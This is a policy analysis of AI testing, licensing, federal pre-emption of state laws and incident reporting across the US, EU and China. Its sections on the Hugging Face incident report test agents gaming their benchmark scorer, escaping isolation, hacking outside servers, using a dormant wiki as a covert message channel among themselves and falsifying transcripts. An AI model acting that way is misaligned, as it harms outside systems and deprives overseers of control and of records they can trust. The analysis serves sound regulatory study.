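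Models can also be dangerous before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a review at the point of release would have come too late. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would intervene earlier. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The pause would avoid the timing problem but would also stop a great deal of harmless research.

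How far tests can support a licence depends on what the law requires them to prove. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said at a 2025 hearing that powerful AI "should not be released until we know it's safe" (The Washington Times, 2025). Existing tests can't meet that standard because they can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model lacks one. Applying the standard literally would therefore block every frontier model. A rule that blocks only models shown to be dangerous is workable, but it will let some dangerous models through.

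Review can also block harmless models. Suppose that developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and that a fairly good test flags 7 of those 10 along with 19 of the 190 harmless ones. Review then reduces the number of dangerous models released from 10 to 3, but 19 of the 26 models it blocks are harmless. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 7 dangerous models might have done and how long the developers of the 19 harmless ones must wait for a second review. It looks worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic, but may not be if the danger is a moderately useful hacking tool.

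The weakest premise at present is probably that the government has the capacity to review models. Gottheimer doubts that private testers have enough capacity, but the government's is also small, and the NSA's main expertise is in codes and computer networks rather than biology. If the agency could run two reviews at once and each took the full 60 days, it would finish about 12 a year. If developers submitted 20 models in a year, the NSA would miss about eight deadlines, and those models could go on sale without its recommendations. Congress can fix this with money and time, and should do so before the duty begins.

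Blocking a release may not protect the public if another developer has a similar model. If a foreign laboratory publishes comparable weights a month after an American release is blocked, the refusal has delayed access to such a model by only a month. S. 2938 would apply to foreign developers that supply the American market, but it is difficult to fine a company with no staff or assets in the country. A month's delay may still help if hospitals and banks use it to repair their software. Gottheimer's June statement called for developers to share dangerous models with operators of critical infrastructure before release, which would let those operators use the delay to prepare.

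The harm from the delay itself is easy to exaggerate. If every leading developer has to wait 60 days, none falls behind another because of the wait, and engineers can keep working in the meantime. The wait is still not trivial, since OpenAI had planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra about a month after Astra itself. The delay harms customers more than developers, particularly customers who would have used the model for medicine or for finding flaws in their own systems.

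Critics also fear that large companies would capture a licensing system and use it to keep out competitors. President Trump has made almost the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies whose leaders are asking for it (WLRN). The fear of capture seems better founded. A start-up with one product that spends $40 million a month would lose about $80 million while it waited 60 days for its first sale, whereas Google could rely on income from its other businesses. Compute thresholds exempt most small firms for now, but the start-ups most likely to challenge the leaders are also the most likely to cross those thresholds.

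Favouritism is a more immediate concern because officials with a veto can use it for unrelated ends. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had held up an application from Apple and Alibaba to offer Apple's AI features in China because of the trade dispute with the United States. The American government is in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. A developer in that position might reasonably fear that officials would deliberately slow its review, and classified criteria would make this hard to prove. The 2024 bill would have helped a little by requiring the government to explain each prohibition and give Congress annual statistics on reviews.

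Finally, a licensing requirement may restrict speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before anyone could show them. It held that such a system must set a short deadline, provide prompt court review, and place the burden of proof on the censor. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights or answers count as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a licensing rule for exporting encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion.

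If courts applied *Freedman* to AI models, the American AI Security Act would be easier to defend because it sets a deadline, and S. 2938 would be harder to defend because it doesn't. A review limited to hacking and weapons would also be easier to defend than one that judges opinions. The Chinese standard tests for security threats and opinions together. It puts incitement to subversion and promotion of terrorism in the same group of risks, and a model has to satisfy the censors on both.

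## How revocation, delay and pre-emption change the rules

How long a testing requirement is likely to last depends partly on who creates it. A president can easily issue or revoke an executive order, but an act of Congress requiring government review of AI models would be hard to pass and hard to repeal.

### What it takes to undo each kind of rule

| Requirement | Who can change it | Procedure | How fast it has happened | What survives |
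|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Board or chief executive | Internal approval | Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026 | Safety staff; evaluators' contracts, until they end |
| Executive order | President | Signature | President Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office | The testing centre, its staff and its agreements |
| Statute | Legislature; for a state law, also Congress | New act | New York amended the RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it | Companies' compliance staff and test routines; copies in other states' laws |
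| Harmonised standard | Standards committee and European Commission | Draft, consultation, usually a vote, then official citation | The first AI standard took 41 months from request to legal effect | Published methods |
| Agency's work | Legislature, through the budget; senior officials | Spending bill or instruction to staff | Officials stopped CAISI publishing assessments in June 2026 | Published methods; staff who move to other evaluators |

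A statute can be less secure than this suggests. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 that dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it, and the state rewrote it before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the rewrite, but they could add to the pressure on the state without succeeding in court.

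A legislature can also weaken a rule without repealing it, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk rules.

Some parts of a rule can remain after the rule is dropped. Executive Order 14110's reporting duty ended with the order, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is now in the laws of several states. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without losing the staff and test methods it built up under the old policy.

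An agency can lose its influence even if the law that created it doesn't change, because it needs money every year. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has no such law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft of June 2026, would have given the centre a legal basis and ten times its present budget. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the money as an appropriation of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. But the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office uses the word "authorized", which normally means Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

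### From the Senate vote to Order 14365

Congress can also displace state laws. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding their own requirements, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules.

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to halt state enforcement of AI laws for ten years. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, explains that the proposal, part of a large budget bill, would have taken funding from states that enforced such laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill for 2026, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

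The Senate had not rejected every form of pre-emption. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Blackburn was leading a bill that combined pre-emption with protections for children and creators. The bill was an attempt to win over senators who would not give up state laws without something in return.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instructs several parts of the government to act against state AI laws:

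- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court. It can argue, for example, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny those states part of their remaining broadband funding.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
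- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

None of this displaces a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge, and the two commissions can't go beyond the powers Congress gave them. The FCC's standard is the most relevant to model evaluation, because the California and New York laws mostly impose reporting and disclosure duties. But the FCC regulates communications, and it isn't obvious that training a model counts as communications.

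The FTC's statement was due in March 2026, but the commission did not vote to seek comments on a draft until 1 July. The draft argues that federal law implicitly displaces a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. The argument about laws that alter a model's answers barely applies to the frontier laws, since they require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, not to change what a model tells its users.

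A White House letter may have had more effect than these formal steps. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, had proposed a bill for models above 10²⁶ operations that would have required public safety plans and incident reports and let whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told a Utah Senate leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill.

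### The lawsuit closest to the frontier laws

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have sued directly over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The closest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, and the trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In July 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

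Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out xAI's three arguments against the law: that it destroys the value of the company's trade secrets, that it is too vague, and that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Only the speech argument could spread to other laws, and much depends on how strict a test the judges apply. Under "strict scrutiny", which xAI wants, few disclosure laws of any kind would be safe. The trial court used an intermediate test, which asks whether the state has a valid interest in the information. California wants a more lenient test.

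If xAI won on that argument, the duties to publish frameworks and test summaries would be at risk. A duty to hire an auditor who reports privately would probably be safer, but the public would learn less from the auditor's findings.

### What Congress might put in place of state laws

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to displace state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Lennett reports that states would keep their general laws, including those protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers, and the rules for their own use of AI. But the framework opposed creating a broad federal AI regulator, and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. It would therefore have removed state rules on frontier models without creating a comparable federal regulator.

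The Great American AI Act offered more in exchange for pre-empting state laws. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, released the draft on 4 June. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and have licensed private bodies audit them every six months. For three years, section 121 would have displaced state laws "specifically" regulating the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

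Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the text did not distinguish this from pre-emption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft turned the existing floor into a federal ceiling. Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while the Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said it could not be a basis for "productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

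The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) of the text in the U.S. House of Representatives stops states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This is narrower than the June draft, which covered all laws aimed at model development, but section 9 has no expiry date.

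California could argue that duties already in force aren't "new". But the sponsors clearly meant to pre-empt them, since the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States would keep laws that don't single out AI developers, so California's attorney general could still bring a case like his current one against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal act.

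On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing section 9(b) with a minimum standard, so that the bill would not pre-empt more protective state laws. She had not released the full text of her proposal by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### One audit duty under three versions of federal law

Illinois's annual audits, which begin in January 2028, show how much depends on this wording. Suppose two companies have each trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The smaller company earned $700 million last year and spent $400 million on AI development over the past three years. The larger earned $1.5 billion and spent $6 billion over the same periods. Illinois covers both because each earned more than $500 million. Suppose also that any federal law takes effect on 1 March 2027.

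| Federal law | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| None | Illinois audit from January 2028 | Illinois audit from January 2028 |
| Ceiling, as in the July bill | No audit | Federal audit duty by March 2028 |
| Floor, as proposed in November | Illinois audit from January 2028 | Federal audit duty, plus any stricter Illinois rules |

Under the ceiling, neither audit applies to the smaller company. The bill's audit duty covers only developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, but section 9(b) exempts every AI developer from state audits of catastrophic risk. Even if a company spending less is unlikely to build the most dangerous models, as the sponsors could reply, that doesn't explain why a state should be unable to audit it.

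The larger company might face stricter rules under the ceiling than under Illinois law alone. The federal minimum requirements for frameworks would stop it from promising very little in its framework to make the audit easy. The maximum penalty would also rise from $1 million for a first violation under Illinois law to $1 million a day.

The ceiling would also create a gap between state and federal enforcement. Section 9 has no separate start date, so it would presumably stop states from enforcing their laws as soon as the bill became law. Developers would then have up to a year to adopt a federal framework. During that year, California might be unable to penalise a company under SB 53 for breaking its published framework, and the federal duty to follow a framework might not have started. Congress could close the gap by delaying pre-emption until the federal duties begin.

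A floor avoids these gaps, but someone has to decide which law is "more protective". Illinois might require more of an auditor while imposing a smaller fine. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and the results might differ. Federal medical privacy rules, which have a similar floor, define what makes a state rule "more stringent", and an AI law would need its own definition.

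### Industry's case and the states' case

In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers argues that companies operating nationwide need consistent rules. Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. He says states might define AI products differently or make demands that are hard to reconcile. He cites some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He adds that small businesses bear the heaviest costs and might withdraw from some states.

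CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue based on the assumption that pre-emption would speed up AI adoption.

These arguments are stronger for AI regulation in general than for the frontier laws. Those laws exempt small companies from their main duties. California and New York require almost the same framework, so one document could largely satisfy both. The arguments would become stronger if states started to prescribe test methods, because a company might then have to run the same hacking test under several harnesses.

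A better argument for federal rules is that a pandemic or a major cyberattack would cross state borders. The federal government also has secure facilities and classified knowledge that no state can match. Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, agrees that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter.

The states' main argument is that they acted while Congress did not. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. The June draft gives him some support, since its frontier rules appear to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues there is no evidence that companies can't comply with existing state laws. Where a state rule contradicts a federal one, courts can already set the state rule aside without a general ban.

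State lawmakers also fear that companies would exploit a vague ban in court. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing the proposed three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it to attack state measures. The dispute over the word "new" in section 9(b) suggests that their concern is justified.

The states' case also has a weakness, because California can effectively set rules for companies whose customers live elsewhere and can't vote in California. But the two sides are closer than this suggests. Schruers says that pre-emption "for its own sake" isn't the objective, and Butler accepts that a strong federal law could provide a common standard. A federal standard for frontier models makes sense, but Congress would take an unnecessary risk by displacing the state laws before the federal system was working.

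### What the midterms change

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. She could then include a floor even if Obernolte still objected. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general's offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. More states may therefore pass frontier laws, and more attorneys general may bring cases under existing consumer laws.

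But Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Order 14365 stays in force until a president revokes it or a court blocks it. The new majorities could try to defund its litigation task force, though a spending bill needs the president's signature too. At a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

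### Rules that last and rules that can change

Companies can plan for a rule that is hard to change, and they can't easily lobby it away after a bad test result. But such a rule may require outdated tests for years. If officials can change a rule quickly, they can keep its tests current, but they can also weaken it quickly. Legislators have several ways to reduce this tradeoff.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), both the audit duties and the freeze on state laws in the June draft would have expired after three years. The sponsors' summary mentions an expiry date only for the freeze. Congress often fails to agree, so it might not renew whatever expired. If both expired, states could regulate again, but federal audits would stop, leaving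 a gap until states acted. If only the freeze expired, states could regulate again while the federal audits continued.

"Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the freeze. If the computation used in frontier training keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 64-fold in that time. With a shorter freeze, states would fall less far behind, but companies would get less of the certainty they want.

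Another option is to make rules easier to tighten than to weaken. A law could let a company strengthen its safety framework immediately but require it to give a regulator 90 days' notice before weakening it. SB 53 doesn't require advance notice.

Legislators can also write the duty into the statute and let an agency adjust the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary would review the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. Until then, section 9(b) would prevent states from imposing their own audits on the model's developer.

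## Cases that fall between the regimes

Most testing rules apply to large, new models that are about to go on sale, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Other dangerous models may come from foreign laboratories, need too little computation to reach a threshold, or become more capable after their release.

The table shows who has duties and powers in five such cases under the rules in force in early December 2026. In the second case, a Chinese laboratory has used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model whose weights anyone can download. That total is above the European threshold but below California's.

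| Case | Who must test | Who learns the result | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | Developer, as far as its own framework promises | California, in periodic summaries of internal risks | Attorneys general, under older laws; perhaps the Commission |
| Foreign open-weight model | Developer, under EU law | Commission; anyone who tests the weights | Commission, against the developer |
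| Capable model below the thresholds | Nobody | Whoever the developer tells | Commission, if it designates the model |
| Released model that gains ability | Developer, under EU law; nobody, if a customer added the tools | Commission; in California the public, after a substantial change | Commission; California's attorney general, if the developer broke its framework |
| Threshold crossed before launch | Developer, which has already done so | Nobody outside the company until launch | Developer; regulators, if someone tells them |

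The table omits Order 14409 because the order doesn't require anyone to test a model and gives officials no power over a release. Consumer protection and similar laws could apply in any of these cases, but the table includes them only where an official has used them.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research model for internal use could find and exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. Mistakes in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and agents with those tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

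About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the program that scored their work operated. They ran code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI gives most of the following chronology in its technical report on the incident.

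| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training gain forbidden access to the internet | A team at OpenAI, at about that time |
| 27 June | An alert leads to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's security responders |
| 5 July | OpenAI shuts down an internal server that agents have taken over | The same responders; a day later, the software's maker |
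| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not who was responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public and law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The company seems to have been slow to understand the incident rather than slow to admit it. It concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

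A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would therefore not have helped much. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and covered the attack, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. A report on the 26 May escape would have been more useful, since it could have reached officials more than a month before the break-in. But that escape did no known harm, and the state laws define incidents mostly by the harm they cause.

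A second case shows the same problem in Europe. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The EU's Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without doing measurable damage. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they can reveal a fault before it causes a crash, and AI regulators could do the same.

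### Which duties applied

Under California's SB 53, a company that reports a critical safety incident must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model (Mayer Brown, 2025), so the legislature expected some incidents to start inside a company. But the act's definitions, which mostly require injury or catastrophic harm, seem to exclude this incident. OpenAI may have had to mention the research model in its periodic summary of risks from internal use, but even a quarterly summary, sent at the end of September, would have reached the state eleven weeks after the attack.

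The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Article 55 of the EU AI Act may not apply to OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI never placed it on the market. But OpenAI does sell Sol, which also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data. The Commission therefore has a stronger case for demanding a report on Sol than on the research model, although Sol played a smaller part in the attack. The Commission's powers to enforce Article 55 began on 2 August, three weeks after the break-in.

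The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes incidents in structured testing, would leave a similar gap. A lawyer could argue that the incident was no longer part of a test once the agents reached Hugging Face, but the bill would still exclude the research model because OpenAI didn't offer it to others. The testing exclusion is sensible because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a sealed environment. Congress could keep the exclusion and still cover any test that affects a computer outside the developer's control.

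That leaves older laws, which California is using to sue OpenAI. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 incidents the state alleges, the total would be about $200,000. The court could count far more violations, but a $200,000 penalty would matter less to OpenAI than the order the state also seeks, which would require the company to monitor and secure future tests. The court would issue that order only if the state wins, long after the event.

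Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Regulators have concentrated on whether companies test enough, but testing a highly capable model with its safeguards off can itself endanger outsiders. The October guidance from CAISSI and two other agencies addresses this danger, but companies don't have to follow it.

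### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine what the agents had done. Three researchers spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than California's attorney general says he got by subpoena.

OpenAI chose the period that the researchers could study, 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the escapes in May, when a response might have prevented the attack. The company's own investigation and repairs were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. METR admits it knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

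A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, METR's report as posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter suggested a law requiring companies to accept an investigation once an incident reaches a set severity, and wanted investigators to have the same access as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence but can't fine anyone. An AI equivalent would suit cases like this one, because engineers may speak more openly to an investigator who doesn't impose penalties.

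Investigators would also need reliable records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A law could require developers to keep a copy of the logs where the agents under test can't alter it. This would cost little compared with the tests themselves and would help the company as much as the investigator.

### Models that stay inside the company

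A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Companies increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones, so a hidden fault in an internal model could affect its successors.

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The best argument that it does is that the Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". The best argument against is that the Act excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and also excludes research, testing and development before a product enters the market or service.

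He reconciles the provisions by treating internal use as covered unless its only purpose is scientific research, and by excluding tests that come before internal use. On this reading, the Act would cover a model that helps a company's lawyers or writes its commercial software. It probably would not cover OpenAI's research model, because only a few employees used it, for internal research, and the attack happened during a test. The phrase "own use in the Union" also gives little basis for covering a model that engineers use in San Francisco. Even a generous reading of the Act may therefore not cover the kind of model that caused the most serious incident so far.

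Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must tell the AI Office in its Model Report how it has used the model internally, including to develop other models. But the report normally arrives around the time of release, after months of internal use, and a model that stays internal may never have one.

### An open-weight model from abroad

The Chinese laboratory in the second case must test its model under Article 55, because an open licence doesn't exempt it. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it or order it to withdraw the model. A fine may be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe, and neither measure affects copies that people have already downloaded.

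The laboratory could try to avoid the duties by excluding the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market then counts as the model's provider. If the Lyon firm rebuilt its CV-screening tool on this model, it could become responsible for testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons, which a firm that sells recruitment software has no staff to do. The rule gives the Commission a company against which it can enforce the duties, but most small firms would do better to choose another model.

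In the United States, the model is too small for the main state laws, and the framework under Order 14409 reportedly covers only proprietary models. China's filing system checks the output of public chatbots and doesn't apply to weights that a company offers only abroad.

Open weights make independent testing easier because any government or university with enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Since CAISI no longer publishes such assessments, a hospital that wants to know whether a model threatens its network would have to rely on another evaluator, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

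Restricting these models would also make them harder for defenders to use. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help end the July attack. It could do so because the model was openly available, which is also why such models can't be recalled. Once a model is in circulation, governments would probably achieve more by testing it within days of publication and warning likely targets than by trying to remove it.

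### A capable model below the threshold

Suppose a start-up uses better training methods to build a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model hacks as well as the best models of a year earlier. The EU requires the start-up to document the model but not to test it for dangerous abilities. California's SB 53 doesn't apply, because its threshold is 12.5 times the computation the start-up used.

The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. An analysis for the California State Assembly explains that the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on which developers to cover. This advice doesn't change the threshold, so a start-up below the threshold would stay outside the law until the legislature passed another bill.

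Order 14409's test suits this case best, because the NSA's director looks at a model's cyber ability rather than its size. The start-up's model could qualify as a covered frontier model even though no binding law treats it as one. But the start-up would have to volunteer, and a small company that has never dealt with the NSA may not realise that its model is strong enough to qualify. The Commission would also have to hear about the model before designating it. Both authorities could look for such models themselves by running a cheap screening test on every new publicly available model.

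### A released model that becomes more capable

A model can gain abilities after its release in at least three ways: its developer can train it further, its developer can give it new tools, or a customer can connect it to their own tools.

Further training is the easiest to regulate. California counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold, so a developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the first version and 2 × 10²⁵ on later training would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and become a frontier developer. Further training can also change how a model behaves in unintended ways. The Next Web reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. A model could learn to do this without crossing any compute threshold.

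New tools are harder to deal with because they don't change the model's weights. California requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the developer could argue that a model with better software around it is still the same version. The EU's Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout the model's life, so the developer of a model with systemic risk would have a weaker excuse for ignoring the tools it adds.

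The Hugging Face attack suggests how much such additions can matter. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. A developer that had tested one agent at a time would have underestimated what 1,200 agents could do together. If that developer later sold a product that let many agents share their work, its original test results would no longer reflect the danger.

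When a customer adds tools to a model, no regime clearly requires anyone to test the combination for catastrophic risks. The customer hasn't trained anything, so it doesn't become a model provider in the EU or a frontier developer in California. Requiring every customer to run a biological weapons test would be unreasonable. But a developer can test its model with the strongest tools that customers commonly use, and repeat the test when those tools improve.

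### A bad result three weeks before launch

Suppose a large American company signed the EU's Code and plans to release a model on 22 December. On 1 December, the company's own test shows that the model has crossed the cyberattack threshold in its safety framework.

In California, the company doesn't have to tell the state about the result, because it isn't a critical safety incident. The company must follow its framework, which might require stronger safeguards. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment before or at release. The public could therefore first learn of the problem on 22 December.

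The company might instead raise the threshold on 2 December. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so it could wait until 1 January, ten days after the launch. The attorney general could argue that the old, published version still applied on the day of release, but he would have had little reason to investigate before the company published the new one.

In the European Union, the Commission should already know about the model, because the company had to notify it on learning that training would exceed 10²⁵ operations. But the Commission doesn't automatically learn about the test. Under the Code, the company may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. If it adds safeguards and changes its assessment by 21 December, it can launch the next day and send the AI Office its reasoning at the same time. The Commission could seek an urgent ban before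 launch only if someone, such as an employee, had warned it.

Under Order 14409, if the company volunteered the model and planned to give it to trusted partners on 15 December, officials would have at most two weeks with it unless the company moved that date. Crossing the company's own threshold wouldn't make the model covered, because the NSA's director uses a separate benchmark.

In all three, the company can keep the result from officials for three weeks. A warning would be most useful during that time, since no one else has the model yet. Legislators could require a developer to notify a regulator within 72 hours of crossing one of its own thresholds. The test would already exist, so the extra burden would be small. But a company could avoid the duty by setting its thresholds higher or running its most revealing tests late. A minimum standard for thresholds and a fixed date for the tests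 would reduce that temptation.

### Results that another government cannot see

If the company did give its model to the NSA, the agency might find a danger the company had missed. The Commission could demand the company's own test records, but the law might bar the company from handing over a classified American finding. The AI Office would then have to find the same danger itself, with much smaller resources, while the model was on sale in Europe.

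American authorities have similar difficulties with one another. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but federal testers have no duty to share their findings with California. The Associated Press reports that in August even Congress was asking why the federal testing centre had stopped publishing its assessments.

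Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that protects it. CAISSI tests models but doesn't regulate them, so it may not qualify. Companies might also share less with CAISSI if its results could reach an authority that can fine them.

A government tester could tell its foreign counterparts which model version it examined, which category of danger it found and how confident it was, without revealing the tasks or the developer's secrets. A regulator that received this notice could use its own powers to investigate. This would not fully reassure companies, but it would avoid passing the attack methods through several governments.

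### One test in several forms

Authorities can also ask for much of the same evidence in different forms and for different purposes. A company that tests a model's hacking ability may have to summarise the result for the public in California, explain it in a Model Report for the AI Office and, from 2028, show an Illinois auditor that it ran the test it promised in its framework. The NSA may also want to run its own version of the test.

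Incident reporting deadlines also differ. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company discovers a serious cybersecurity breach that meets every regime's definition of a reportable incident. It must report to New York by 4 March, to the AI Office by 6 March under the Code, and to California by 16 March. California requires a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The AI Office requires the chain of events, the available evidence and an analysis of the root cause, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

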